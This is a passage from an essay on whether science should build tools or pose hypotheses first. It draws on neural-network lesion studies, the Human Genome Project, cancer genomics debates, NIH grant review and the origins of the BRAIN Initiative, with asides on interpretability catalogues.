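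Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, tested whether a better instrument could correct the lesion results. They used an evolutionary algorithm to produce a small neural network that plays *Space Invaders*. It scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for a typical person. Then they removed its neurons and connections one at a time. Cutting the connection from neuron 0 back to itself did more damage than any other single lesion, yet removing neuron 0 and all 11 of its connections had almost no effect.

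To resolve this, they removed many combinations of neurons and calculated each neuron's Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly among those who produced it. Neurons join the network one after another in a random order, and each gets credit for the change in score when it joins:

*γᵢ = average of [v(S with i) − v(S)]*

In this formula, *S* is the set of neurons added before neuron *i*, *v* is the network's score with only those neurons working, and the average is over many random orders. Suppose a network scores 10 if either of two neurons works and 0 if neither does. Removing one neuron at a time makes both look useless, because the other keeps the score at 10. Their Shapley values are 5 each, since each neuron adds 10 points when it comes first and none when it comes second.

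Neuron 0 was the most important in the network by this measure. Fakhar and Hilgetag reached that result by improving the lesion method, without a new theory of the network or the game. A ranking does not explain how the network plays, so they had to examine the network's mechanisms separately to learn that the main contributions came from two neurons that inhibit themselves and each other.

Sorting the transistors by type was also a partial success. Jonas and Kording first tried it two years before the main study, in *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2015). Using the position and wiring of transistors around the registers, their algorithm separated those that store a state from those that mostly invert a signal, and identified groups that control the arithmetic unit and a data bus. These are real differences in function, although all the transistors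 are physically the same type.

In the chip study, a particular set of instruments, used on limited data and without a theory of computing, failed to recover a known design. This does not establish that theory has to come first. Better instruments can recover more, but neither the earlier nor the later analysis described the chip in terms of fetching, decoding and adding.

### Chips, brains and Marr's cash register

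Some critics deny that neuroscientists can learn anything about their methods from a chip, because engineers designed it and brains evolved. Jonas and Kording also warn against generalising from processors to brains, but they reply that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse, since it is smaller, has no random noise and contains a single type of transistor, where a human brain contains hundreds of types of neuron. Lazebnik had similarly argued that a method that struggles with a simple system is unlikely to do better with a complex one.

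This reply works only if the method suits both systems equally well. Tuning curves, for example, could be more informative in a brain if neighbouring neurons tend to share a function, although Jonas and Kording suspect that this apparent order may be an illusion. In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) proposes a more precise standard. The test system must not violate the tool's assumptions, but it does not have to work like a brain. Lindsay prefers artificial neural networks to a microprocessor because they consist of many simple parallel units that combine weighted inputs, much as many neuroscientists picture the brain.

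The objection is also a problem for people who start from behaviour. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether a hierarchy like the chip's can summarise the brain. *Artifacts and levels of abstraction* traces Marr's three levels to the stages in which an engineer designs a machine: deciding what it should do, choosing a procedure, and building it. Evolution need not have produced brains that divide up this way. Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij, in *Modern Alchemy*, go further and argue that reverse engineering makes sense only for things that somebody engineered. If brains differ from artefacts enough to dismiss the chip study, that difference also weakens the claim that a brain has a separate algorithmic level for behavioural research to discover.

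### Grading an instrument

The chip study is most useful as a way to test an instrument before researchers trust it on a system they do not understand, a use Jonas and Kording themselves recommend. Because they knew the chip's design, they could tell that the link from the registers to the accumulator was real and that the link between the two parts of the decoder was not. In a brain, both links would have appeared on the same diagram, with no known design to check them against.

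Lindsay warns that researchers who already know the answer may credit a method with a discovery they made partly from their own knowledge. The chip study gives some grounds for this concern. Jonas and Kording chose to use six components by hand because that number gave the most interpretable results. They then recognised the clock by comparing the components with a list of known signals, which nobody has for a brain.

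Lindsay therefore suggests testing tools on trained networks whose algorithms nobody knows, and grading the results on four levels. At the lowest level, the analysis finds nothing that researchers can interpret. At the second, the results offer some intuition but are too vague to act on. At the third, they are clear enough to guide a new experiment, and at the highest, that experiment confirms what the analysis suggested. For instance, if an analysis appears to separate the part of a network's activity that represents a handwritten digit from the part that represents visual noise, removing the noise part should make the network better at recognising digits.

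Experiments are a good way to test a specific claim, but they can miss a mistaken interpretation. A researcher who believed that certain transistors were specific to *Donkey Kong* could predict, correctly every time, that disabling one would stop that game and leave the others running. Only somebody who knew the design could say that the transistor was part of an adder. Testing an instrument on a known system can also reveal what the instrument fails to find, as when Granger causality missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

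A better way to address Lindsay's concern is to have one group choose a system that it understands and that meets the instrument's assumptions, and have another group apply the instrument without knowing how the system works. As Lindsay recommends, they should fix the set of tests in advance and report every result, including the failures. An instrument that passes may still fail on a brain or a large language model, which may violate assumptions that the test system met. A failure is easier to act on, because a team that gets false connections from its instrument in a known circuit has little reason to believe the connections it gets in an unknown one.

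## The case for cataloguing everything: the Human Genome Project

Lazebnik's imaginary biologists had a complete list of a radio's parts and still could not repair it. People who favour cataloguing accept that a list alone explains nothing, but they expect it to make later questions easier to answer, because researchers will no longer have to find each part before studying what it does. Leroy Hood's discovery science is a research programme based on this idea, and it leaves the hypotheses to the people who use the list.

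The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, is the best test of the idea. Its main aim was to sequence human DNA, that is, to read the order of the roughly three billion chemical letters, or bases, in one set of human chromosomes.

### One gene at a time, or all of them

Most biologists first heard the proposal to sequence the whole human genome in March 1986, when *Science* published *A Turning Point in Cancer Research* by the Nobel laureate Renato Dulbecco. Virologists had discovered how a few viral genes can start a tumour, but they could not explain progression, the slow process by which a tumour becomes malignant. Researchers could look for the genes involved piecemeal or sequence the whole genome. The piecemeal search looked easier, but Dulbecco expected it to take a vast amount of work, especially if cancers of different organs involved different genes. With the full sequence,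 biologists would be able to make a marker for every gene and see which genes were active in which cells, which would narrow the search.

This is a claim about shared costs. Suppose each of *N* studies has to spend *s* on finding the stretch of DNA it needs, and would spend only *s′* if a catalogue existed. A catalogue that costs *C* pays for itself when

*N(s − s′) > C*

Three months later Walter Gilbert, who had shared a Nobel prize for his work on sequencing, gave a value for *C* at an evening session at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. According to *Early Skirmishes*, a chapter of the history *The Gene Wars*, he pointed out that the world's sequence data were growing by only about two million bases a year, so the human genome would take more than a thousand years at that rate. A dedicated effort could finish in a reasonable time, but at about a dollar a base it would cost $3 billion.

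The figure caused an uproar. The geneticist David Botstein won loud applause for warning that the project would "indenture all of us, especially the young people". He said that if Lewis and Clark had mapped the American West a millimetre at a time, they would still be somewhere in North Dakota. In the debate that followed, the cancer biologist Robert Weinberg expected geneticists to wade through "a sea of drivel" to reach a few small islands of information. Joseph Gall noted that salamanders have ten times as much DNA as humans, which suggested that much DNA carried little information. He proposed sequencing only the parts that code for proteins.

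Botstein worried about who would pay the cost, *C*, since the money might come out of his colleagues' grants. Weinberg and Gall doubted that sequencing most of the bases would make anyone's searches easier. If they were right, a catalogue of genes alone would help nearly as much for a small fraction of the price. Gilbert partly conceded on the spot, agreeing to start with the 1% of the genome that had a known function.

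### What the sceptics agreed to

The National Research Council, which advises the American government, then set up a committee under Bruce Alberts, a biologist who had recently written an editorial against big science. Botstein joined the committee. Gilbert left it early in 1987 to found a sequencing company, and according to *Early Skirmishes*, his departure made it easier for the sceptics to help redefine the project.

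The committee's report, *Mapping and Sequencing the Human Genome* (National Research Council, 1988), backed a genome project but put mapping before the sequencing that Gilbert wanted most. A genetic linkage map records how often two traits are inherited together, and a physical map gives the positions of landmarks along the DNA. Other groups would study mice, flies, worms and yeast, partly because it is much easier to find out what a gene does in those organisms. Comparing species would also help identify important stretches of DNA, which tend to stay unchanged through evolution.

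Mass sequencing had to wait for better technology. Each part of the project was supposed to promise a five- to tenfold gain in scale or efficiency, and pilot groups would try to sequence roughly a million bases in a row, five to ten times the longest stretch anyone had sequenced. The committee also suggested a unit that would re-sequence a small share of each group's output to check its accuracy.

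All this would cost $200 million a year for 15 years, or $3 billion in total, the same as Gilbert's figure. But the committee wanted this to be new money, equal to about 3% of federal spending on biological research, which partly answered Botstein. The maps also made the project less risky, because they would help people find disease genes even if nobody ever sequenced the rest of the genome, or if Gilbert was wrong about the value of the full sequence. Hood had argued for a similar order in July 1986, when he called massive sequencing premature and asked for better technology first. The Human Genome Project, biology's best-known catalogue, therefore began largely as a programme to build instruments.

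Time's *The Gene Hunt* credits the report with shifting opinion in the project's favor. David Baltimore, another Nobel laureate, had said he shivered at the thought of the project, but he now supported it. Botstein still wanted to be able to "slap it down if it becomes a monster".

Some biologists never accepted the project, which they saw as routine production that would take money from investigators pursuing their own questions. In *Yes*, an opinion piece for *The Scientist*, Bernard Davis objected that more than 95% of the genome did not code for any function biologists could recognise. He also complained that the idea had come from an administrator at the Department of Energy rather than from geneticists with a pressing need. Davis and colleagues argued in *The Human Genome and Other Initiatives* (*Science*, July 1990) that the programme would best reach its goals if related programmes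 competed less for funding.

### Under budget and 8% short

The project finished in April 2003, more than two years early. According to NHGRI's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003), it cost $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, against the $3 billion that Congress had expected. NHGRI is the National Human Genome Research Institute, the part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) that led the American work together with the Department of Energy (DOE). Figures from DOE compare the goals with the results:

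| | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic map | 600 to 1,500 markers | 3,000 markers (1994) |
| Physical map | 30,000 landmarks | 52,000 landmarks (1998) |
| Sequence | 95% of the gene-containing part, at 99.99% accuracy | 99% of that part, at 99.99% accuracy (2003) |
| Capacity and cost | 500 million bases a year at under $0.25 each | More than 1,400 million a year at under $0.09 each |

The finished sequence had fewer than 400 gaps, down from about 150,000 in the 2000 draft. The phrase "gene-containing part" matters, though, because the sequence left out long repetitive regions that the machines of the time could not handle. *Beyond the Human Genome Project* (Taylor, Eizenga and colleagues, 2024) compares assembling a genome to doing a jigsaw puzzle. Repetitive DNA is like the blue sky, where a piece may fit equally well in several places.

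*The complete sequence of a human genome* (Nurk, Koren and colleagues, 2022) finally filled in the missing 8%. The team combined very accurate readings of about 20,000 bases with less accurate ones of more than 100,000, which were long enough to span many repeats. They used a cell line with two nearly identical copies of each chromosome, so they did not have to tell the copies apart. The resulting sequence has 3.055 billion bases and about one error in ten million, a thousand times better than the 2003 standard. It covers every chromosome except Y, which followed a year later. The new regions contain 1,956 predicted genes, of which only 99 are likely to code for proteins. Davis and Gall were right that protein-coding genes are scarce in much of the genome, but these regions also include the centromeres, which cells need to divide properly.

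### The price of a genome

Sequencing continued to get cheaper after the project ended. Wetterstrand and LoTempio, in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, put the cost of one human genome at $95 million in September 2001, $7.1 million in October 2007 and $562 in May 2022. The cost fell by a factor of about 170,000, whereas halving every two years would have reduced it by a factor of only about 1,300. The steepest drop came when NHGRI's centres switched to a new generation of machines at the start of 2008. By that October, a genome cost about a twentieth as much as a year earlier.

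NIH helped bring down the cost of sequencing, both as a customer and as a funder of inventors. NHGRI's budget for sequencing centres rose from $23 million in 1996 to $199 million in 2002, and from 2001 the centres reported their costs in a standard form. In 2003 the institute called for technology that could sequence anyone's genome for less than $1,000, and from 2004 it gave grants to university and company groups trying to build it. It is hard to say how much of the fall in cost those grants caused, because companies also invested heavily.

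The $562 is also less than the full cost of learning something from a genome, because NHGRI leaves technology development, quality control and most data analysis out of its figures. Since 2008 NHGRI has also assumed that researchers can line up short fragments against the existing human sequence. Without that reference they would have to read each genome more times, so part of the fall in cost is due to the original catalogue.

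Medicine has benefited more slowly. Scientists knew of fewer than 100 human disease genes in 1990 and more than 1,400 in 2003, and one database now describes the genetic basis of nearly 7,000 disorders and traits, as Taylor and colleagues report. Researchers would have found some of these genes without the project, and knowing which gene causes a disease does not provide a treatment. Dulbecco had hoped the sequence might even lead to a general cure for cancer, if all tumours progressed in much the same way.

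### Weinberg against Golub

In 2010, *Nature* published two essays on cancer genomics that returned to the argument. In "Hypotheses first", Weinberg called the successes of the Human Genome Project indisputable, despite his earlier remark about drivel. But he objected to the subsequent sequencing of whole tumour genomes, which he said had produced a few new cancer genes and no agreement on how many mutations it takes to make a tumour. He warned that one large project might displace 20 or 30 small ones, and that bright young people would stay away from small laboratories that could not get grants.

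Weinberg did praise large-scale screens that inhibit genes across the whole genome to find those that contribute to cancer. Researchers who run such a screen do not know which genes they will find, but they decide beforehand what change in the cell to look for.

Todd Golub replied with "Data first", which argued, in Cottenie's summary in *Hypotheses or data first*, that the data-driven approach had led to breakthroughs that hypothesis-driven research could not have made. *The value of cancer genomics* (2010), a post on the blog Omics! Omics! that also disagreed with Weinberg, gives a good example in IDH1, a gene he had listed among the modest dividends. The gene encodes an enzyme involved in ordinary metabolism, and researchers found mutations in it when they sequenced brain tumours and leukaemias. The mutant enzyme appears to make unusual products that favour cancer, and searches in most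 other kinds of tumour found no such mutations.

Most of the evidence on who was right comes from the Cancer Genome Atlas, an American programme that began with a $100 million pilot in 2006. By 2016 it had covered 33 kinds of cancer and more than 11,000 samples. Anya Plutynski, in *The Cancer Genome Atlas Project*, describes results that support Golub. Researchers used the data to divide breast cancer into four molecular types, and found that some cancers from different kinds of cell resemble each other more than they resemble cancers from their own kind of cell. IDH mutations have also led to treatments. American regulators approved leukaemia drugs aimed at mutant IDH2 in 2017 and mutant IDH1 in 2018. But the Atlas's promoters had cited gefitinib as an example of the kind of targeted drug it would produce, and regulators approved gefitinib in 2003, before the Atlas existed.

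Weinberg's doubts about interpretation also proved justified. The Atlas's researchers wanted to separate "driver" mutations, which help a tumour grow, from "passengers", which have no effect on it. They expected five to eight important mutations in each kind of cancer, and thought larger samples would make them stand out. Instead, the number of candidates grew with the amount of data. The second leukaemia genome they sequenced had more than 500 mutations, and an analysis of 178 lung tumours picked out 450 genes.

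A simple model shows how this can happen. If mutations strike at random at a rate of *μ* per base, the number that analysts should expect by chance in a gene of length *L*, over *n* tumours, is

*expected mutations = n × L × μ*

A gene ten times as long collects ten times as many mutations. One very large gene turned up in every cancer until analysts corrected for its size. They had also used a single average mutation rate, *μ*, although the real rate varies between tumours and between parts of the genome. Genes in regions that mutate often therefore have more mutations than the formula predicts, and a larger *n* only makes the excess look more convincing. Plutynski cites an estimate that up to 40% of the findings in the Atlas's original papers may have been false positives.

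The data exposed the mistake, as Golub's side might point out, but researchers needed a better hypothesis about how mutations arise before they could get a trustworthy list of drivers. Sequencing also became cheap enough that other expenses now dominate. Timothy Ley, who worked on the leukaemia genomes, told Plutynski that collecting and annotating samples now costs far more than sequencing their genes. Weinberg correctly expected insights to become less expensive as the technology did. His prediction about young scientists is harder to check because their careers depend on many things besides the genomics budget.

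### Why one catalogue worked better than the other

The human genome sequence had several advantages over the list of cancer drivers. Its target was finite, since a genome has a fixed number of bases and everyone agrees on what a base is. Anyone could check its completeness by counting the gaps, and a second laboratory could measure its error rate by reading the same DNA again. Nurk and colleagues compared their sequence with 647 stretches that others had already sequenced from the same cell line. It matched 644 of them almost perfectly, and the other three stretches turned out to contain errors.

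The fourth advantage was that many researchers could use the same reference genome. More than 99% of the bases in a new person's genome match the reference, so a laboratory studying diabetes and one studying human migration can use the same coordinates. But one genome cannot represent everyone. *Rare disease genomics in an era of human pangenomics* describes a project that has sequenced 65 people from diverse populations, and 39% of the chromosomes it assembled are complete from end to end.

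A neural network's weights are something like a finished genome sequence, available in full and without reading errors as soon as training ends. A catalogue of features is an attempt to identify the meaningful parts, which makes it more like the list of drivers.

A catalogue of sparse autoencoder features has no fixed size, because researchers choose how many features the autoencoder may learn. They can partly test its completeness by measuring how much of the network's activity the features fail to rebuild, but this measurement doesn't identify which concepts are missing. The error rate is harder to establish because, as Hu and colleagues report, independently trained autoencoders can disagree about individual features. The labels need a separate check, a problem biologists also met when they tried to annotate the whole genome in the ENCODE project.

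The number of users is uncertain too. Biologists have used the human sequence for more than 20 years, whereas an SAE is usually tied to one model, and developers replace their models often. But an SAE costs far less than $2.7 billion, and a catalogue with a small *C* can be worth building even if *N* is small.

The committee's advice from 1988 fits this situation better than Gilbert's original plan. An interpretability team could start with one part of one model. A second team could train its own SAE on the same part and label a sample of the features without seeing the first team's labels. How often the two teams disagreed would indicate whether a catalogue of the whole model was worth making yet.

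## Grant review, descriptive research and the defence of exploration

Weinberg feared that large catalogues would take money from small laboratories with hypotheses of their own. In ordinary grant review, however, projects without a hypothesis have tended to be at a disadvantage. NIH has advised applicants for R01 grants, which mostly pay for projects that scientists propose themselves, that a "strong grant application is driven by a strong, solid hypothesis". Case Western Reserve University, where the philosopher Chris Haufe studied how NIH chooses projects, quotes this advice.

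In *Why do funding agencies favor hypothesis testing?*, Haufe (2013) traces the preference partly to Karl Popper's idea that good science consists of testing claims. But Haufe thinks it matters more that reviewers find hypothesis-driven proposals relatively easy to judge. Such proposals also look safer, because they usually go one step beyond a theory that has already survived some tests.

### What "descriptive" means

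Reviewers often dismiss research as "descriptive", which strictly means that it collects information without a particular question in mind. "Fishing expedition" is a ruder name for the same thing. Casadevall and Fang (2008), in *Descriptive Science*, quote a rule of the journal *Infection and Immunity* against "purely descriptive" papers. Astronomy and palaeontology are almost entirely descriptive, since nobody can experiment on a star or a geological epoch. Casadevall and Fang think reviewers may reasonably ask for more than description once a field can do experiments.

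Their example is a survey of cytokines, proteins that immune cells use as signals. Researchers who see the level of one cytokine rise during an infection might infer that it is important, though the rise could be only a by-product. If they then block the cytokine and see one effect, and increase it and see the opposite, reviewers will call the same study hypothesis-driven.

The complaint is therefore often that the study lacks a perturbation. The American Society for Cell Biology (ASCB) likewise distinguishes description, which analyses an object without acting on it, from "mechanistic" work, which manipulates it. By that standard, a list of the features active on refused prompts is descriptive, and steering with those features would make the study mechanistic.

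Reviewers are not always so careful. Casadevall and Fang (2009), in *Mechanistic Science*, complain that "mechanistic" and "descriptive" often serve as synonyms for good and bad. Rajan, in *Would Harvey, Sulston, and Darwin Get Funded Today?*, recalls a colleague on an NIH panel dismissing a proposal as "descriptive", which was "the kiss of death". Rajan objects that reviewers would now dismiss William Harvey's account of the circulation of the blood and John Sulston's family tree of the cells in a small worm in the same way. But these examples, like the lists of prizewinning instruments, leave out the projects that failed.

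Instruments fit the reviewers' standard even less well than surveys do. A researcher who conducts a survey can add an experiment on its most interesting result, but someone proposing a new microscope may have no result to follow up.

### The case for asking

A hypothesis helps a grant panel rank proposals on unrelated subjects. Haufe (2013), in *What makes an exploratory project good?*, explains that the theory behind a hypothesis gives referees a good deal of information about a project's merit. If a team proposes to test whether blocking a certain protein slows an infection, referees can ask why anyone expects this, how large an effect would matter and what result would prove the team wrong. If another team proposes to measure every protein in infected cells, those questions have no obvious answers. The second plan may be excellent, but referees could have trouble telling it from a vague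 one.

Hypotheses also help limit false positives. Suppose researchers test *m* proteins, none of which has any real effect, and count a result as a finding if chance alone would produce it with probability *α*. The number of false findings they should expect is

*αm*

If none of 1,000 proteins has a real effect, a team that tests them all at the usual threshold of 0.05 should expect 50 false positives on average. A team that names one of those proteins beforehand and tests only that one should expect 0.05.

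This argument for hypotheses is weaker than it looks. The team that surveys 1,000 proteins can lower its significance threshold to 0.05/1,000, or check its candidates in a second set of samples. And naming a hypothesis gives little protection against false positives if researchers can still choose, after seeing the data, which measurements count as a test of it. Reviewers could ask either team how it plans to deal with false positives. It is harder to replace hypotheses as a basis for comparing proposals because, in Haufe's view, reviewers do not yet have good principles for telling strong exploratory projects from weak ones.

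### Exploration as a method

Some historians and philosophers think the choice between tools and questions is false. This is a fourth position, alongside those of the tool-builder, the question-first researcher and the cataloguer. Much of their evidence comes from studies of exploratory experimentation, a term that Steinle, Richard Burian and Rose-Mary Sargent introduced independently in the 1990s, according to Beauchemin and Staley.

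Steinle studied how André-Marie Ampère and Michael Faraday followed up Hans Christian Ørsted's discovery in 1820 that electricity and magnetism interact. He gives exploratory experiments a prominent role in the work of both men, who arrived at incompatible theories. Burian's main example is the biologist Jean Brachet, whose group, as Elliott recounts, altered the normal workings of cells to look for correlations between where and when nucleic acids were present and the changes that followed. Brachet had a question about what nucleic acids do, but the experiments did not depend on a particular answer to it.

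Laura Franklin suggests that exploration is becoming more central to biology as instruments make it possible to measure many genes or proteins at once. Biologists need a good reason to pick a protein if they can measure only one per experiment, but they lose little by including proteins that nobody suspects if they can measure thousands together. A new instrument can thus change how much of a hypothesis a researcher needs before starting.

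The philosopher Jutta Schickore objects that this literature describes what exploratory researchers do without explaining how they establish that their results are true. Grant panels have the same difficulty, since they can accept that exploration is a respectable method and still not know when a particular exploration has succeeded.

### A gorilla in the data

Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *A hypothesis is a liability*, tried to measure the disadvantages of holding a hypothesis. They adapted a well-known psychology experiment in which people count basketball passes in a video and about half fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit walking through the game.

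In the new version, students analysed a dataset that supposedly gave the body mass index of 1,786 people and the number of steps each took in one day, with men and women in separate files. Yanai and Lercher had made up the numbers so that a plot of steps against body mass index showed a gorilla waving. They asked one group to consider three hypotheses: that men and women differed in their average number of steps, that women who walked more had a lower body mass index, and that men who walked more had a higher one. They also asked this group what else, if anything, it could conclude. They asked the other group only what it concluded from the data.

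Bayesian Spectacles' *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX*, a reanalysis by the statisticians Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau, gives the counts:

| | Found the gorilla | Missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Three hypotheses | 5 | 14 |
| No hypothesis | 9 | 5 |

Yanai and Lercher reported that students without a hypothesis were almost five times more likely to find the gorilla. That figure is a ratio of odds. The odds were 9 to 5 for students without a hypothesis and 5 to 14 for those with one, a ratio of about 5 (their own method gave 4.8). Among students without a hypothesis, 64% found the gorilla, compared with 26% of those with one, so they were about 2.4 times as likely to find it.

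The evidence is modest, since the study had only 33 students. Wagenmakers and Gronau calculated that the results were 5.88 times as likely if hypotheses make people miss the gorilla as if hypotheses make no difference. Someone who started out thinking the two possibilities equally likely should still put the chance of no effect at about 14%. If the analysis also allows for hypotheses helping people find the gorilla, the ratio drops to about 3.

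The design also leaves the cause uncertain. The first group had three extra tasks, none of which required a plot, and any three specific tasks might have had the same effect, even without a hypothesis. A third group, asked to calculate some averages and correlations without any prediction about them, would have helped to separate the effect of having a hypothesis from the effect of having extra tasks.

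Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021) raised different objections in *The data-hypothesis relationship*. They argued that finding a gorilla is nothing like making a discovery, because everybody recognises a gorilla, and that one in health data is about as relevant as a gorilla-shaped cloud is to a meteorologist. They compared the study to a magician's misdirection. In an earlier experiment, 83% of radiologists looking for lung nodules had missed a gorilla inserted in the scans, although it was 48 times the size of a nodule. Felin and colleagues expected that the radiologists would have found it if asked to look for an animal. In their view, people see what their questions prepare them to see, and exploration without a hypothesis is impossible because choosing how to search already requires some idea of what might be found.

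Yanai and Lercher (2021) replied in *The data-hypothesis conversation* that they had meant the hypotheses to distract, because they wanted to know whether hypotheses do so. The gorilla was only a way to check whether a student had plotted the data, an ordinary first step that can also reveal clusters and outliers. They accused their critics of stretching the word "hypothesis" to cover any expectation or guess. Their argument is stronger here. Felin and colleagues admit to using the word broadly, and if every choice of instrument counts as a hypothesis, any proposal that chooses an instrument would satisfy a reviewer who demands one. Felin and colleagues' remark about nets is still a useful warning to tool-builders, because an instrument can only detect what its design allows.

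### The funny current

The two sides then argued over a real discovery that one of the critics, the physiologist Denis Noble, had helped to make. In 1975 Noble and two colleagues published a model of how electrical currents produce rhythm in the heart's conducting system. A few years later, Hilary Brown, Dario DiFrancesco and Susan Noble examined the sinus node, the heart's natural pacemaker, and found a current that switched on and off almost as the model predicted.

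According to the model, the current should have changed direction once the inside of the cell became negative enough. Instead it kept growing, and the laboratory nicknamed it the "funny" current. A year later DiFrancesco showed that what they had taken for a potassium current was a sodium current passing through a different class of channel. He and Denis Noble spent about five years reworking the mathematical theory and published a new model in 1985.

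Yanai and Lercher saw this as data leading to a question nobody had set out to ask. Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021) replied in *Data bias* that the current was odd only compared with the 1975 model. Many channels carry currents that keep growing under those conditions. The measurements were also partly misleading, and researchers needed the later theory to tell which ones to trust.

Both accounts can be right. The researchers based their expectations on the old model, the recordings contradicted it in a way they had not predicted, and a new model explained the contradiction. Describing the work as either data-first or hypothesis-first would leave out part of what happened.

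This is good support for the fourth position as a description of research over a decade, but it is less help to a panel deciding what to fund this year. Casadevall and Fang also call description and hypothesis-testing complementary, but the two can still compete for the same grant. A funder that accepts the fourth position has to decide how long exploration may last before it should produce something to test, and some interpretability researchers set themselves a time limit for that reason.

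### What NIH asks now

NIH has since grouped its five older review criteria into three factors, for grants reaching its advisory councils from October 2025. Reviewers score the first two, "Should it be done?" and "Can it be done well?", from 1 to 9, with 1 the best. For the third, they judge only whether the applicants have sufficient expertise and resources to do the work (NIH, 2025).

None of these questions requires a hypothesis. A new instrument could do well on the first if many laboratories need it, and on the second if the applicants have a sound plan for building and checking it. But reviewers can still treat a hypothesis as the normal sign of a good plan, and new wording may do little to change that habit.

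NIH also has separate funding for work that does not fit the usual pattern. Its R21 grants support early-stage exploratory projects and do not require preliminary data. However, the Good Science Project, which campaigns to reform American science funding, quotes official advice that most R21 applicants include such data and that those who do tend to succeed more often. Limiting exploration to an early stage also does not suit all research. The heart researchers, for example, moved back and forth between measurements and models for years. The Pioneer Award gives individual scientists five years of support, but the programme is small. Stephan and Franzoni (2023) put it at about $37 million a year, or 0.15% of what NIH spends on research outside its own laboratories, and only about 5% of applicants succeed.

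NIH has funded instrument development through dedicated programmes, such as NHGRI's grants for cheaper sequencing and later the BRAIN Initiative. The sequencing grants suggest an answer to Haufe's problem. A target like the $1,000 genome lets reviewers compare rival designs and later check whether one has worked, although it does not indicate what anyone will discover with the machine.

### Did biology lose useful tools?

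A preference for hypotheses has plausibly deprived biology of some good instruments, but nobody has measured the loss. Haufe showed that NIH's instructions favoured hypothesis-driven work. To find out how this affected science, researchers would need to know which tool proposals panels rejected and what became of the ideas. They could, for instance, compare proposals that narrowly won funding with those that narrowly missed it, following both groups for ten years.

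This requires records that NIH has been reluctant to share. In 2022 it refused to give the National Academies its panels' rankings of applications for two small-business grant programmes. The Good Science Project says this hindered an evaluation that Congress had requested. The project's *Why Federal Science Agencies Should Share More Data* adds that no one knows much about far more basic questions, such as whether grants should go to people or to projects.

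Published papers are a poor substitute because researchers adapt to what funders want. Physics Today reports that a biomechanics specialist told the biologist McNeill Alexander that he did hypothesis-driven research because of his British funding agency. Yanai and Lercher admit to tidying up their own work. They once assembled data on the evolution of the bacterium *E. coli* to support a hypothesis about how bacteria spread into new environments. Their more interesting finding was that none of more than 3,000 metabolic innovations had required more than one transfer of DNA from another microbe. They say editors and reviewers prefer a story in which the hypothesis came first.

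Researchers can also get funding for an instrument by proposing to test a hypothesis. Chile's main fund for basic science, FONDECYT, stated in its 1998 rules that it would support only projects that verified or demonstrated working hypotheses. The neuroscientist Pedro Maldonado applied for a grant to test the idea that the brain groups the parts of a visible object by making the neurons that respond to them fire in synchrony. Earlier experiments had mostly used anaesthetised animals or animals trained to keep their eyes still, but Maldonado wanted to record from cats that were free to look around natural scenes.

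Much of the money went on equipment and supplies, including an eye-tracker and parts for making amplifiers and electrodes. The planned comparison with earlier experiments was harder than expected, partly because cats do not explore pictures much. Maldonado switched to monkeys. The most productive results were about how brain activity relates to eye movements, the last of the proposal's three aims.

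An instrument can therefore still be built under strict rules, as long as its builder can attach it to a respectable hypothesis. That is probably hardest for dull, general-purpose tools that no single project has much reason to build. If the preference for hypotheses did keep useful tools from being built in biology, they were probably mostly of this kind, and their absence would be hard to notice.

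## Planning tools before discoveries: the BRAIN Initiative

The BRAIN Initiative (Brain Research through Advancing Innovative Neurotechnologies) is an American neuroscience programme whose planners wanted to develop new tools first and make discoveries later. President Barack Obama launched it in April 2013, and NIH began funding projects in the 2014 fiscal year. Congress gave the programme its own money, so NIH could support instruments that would probably have been hard to fund through ordinary grant review. Because the planners wrote down what they expected and by when, the programme is good evidence on whether people can plan useful tools.

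### Every spike from every neuron

The programme grew out of a meeting at Chicheley Hall, an English country house, in September 2011. In *The Origins of the BRAIN Initiative*, the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste (2017) recalls proposing there that researchers find a way to record "every spike from every neuron" in a circuit. A spike is the brief electrical pulse a neuron uses to signal to other cells. Yuste compared studying neurons singly to watching television one pixel at a time. Several people objected that the plan was impossible, would cost too much or would produce more data than researchers could handle. George Church, a pioneer of the Human Genome Project, replied that critics had said the same about that project.

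That evening Church, Yuste and three others drafted a proposal, *The Whole Brain Activity Map*, modeled on the genome project. They published their scientific case in *The Brain Activity Map Project and the Challenge of Functional Connectomics* (2012). They argued that a circuit's function emerges from the coordinated activity of many neurons, and that researchers therefore need a full record of that activity.

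Alivisatos, Chun and colleagues (2013) then described the project in *Science* as "essentially a technology-building research program". They wanted neuroscientists to be able to monitor or control tens of thousands of neurons within five years, at least ten times as many by year ten, and a million by year fifteen. The best methods of 2011 could record about 1,000 neurons at once.

John Donoghue signed the *Science* article but told The Brown Daily Herald in 2013 that the goal of recording whole human brains was too "grandiose". He still wanted tools to come first. Once neuroscientists had them, he said in Scientific American's *Big Neuroscience*, they could do the experiments, and the experiments could drive theory.

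Partha Mitra, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, attacked the goal itself in Scientific American's *What's Wrong with the Brain Activity Map Proposal*. A complete recording shows what a brain did on one occasion, whereas neuroscientists want to know what it can do. A tape recorder that plays back someone's English sentences does not know English. A little arithmetic supports Mitra. If each of *N* neurons either fires or stays silent in a given millisecond, the number of possible patterns is

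*2ᴺ*

Just 22 neurons can produce about 4.2 million patterns, which is more than the 3.6 million milliseconds in an hour. Many of those patterns may never occur in a living brain, but researchers cannot tell from a recording whether a missing pattern is impossible or just did not occur during that recording.

Mitra thought the proposal neglected the connections between neurons and the physiology of each cell, which in his view determine what a circuit can do. He also argued that the proposal's appeal to emergence counted against it. Physicists worked out the laws of heat from measurements of whole gases, long before they could describe how the molecules move, because most molecular detail makes no difference at the larger scale. If brain function is collective in the same way, behaviour may be a better place to start than spikes. Krakauer and colleagues later made much the same argument.

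These are strong objections to a complete activity map as a goal but weaker objections to the tools, since a device that records 10,000 neurons can be useful even if recording every neuron would be pointless. Mitra accepted that neuroscientists needed to record from many neurons and that technology can bring unforeseen benefits.

### The ten-year plan

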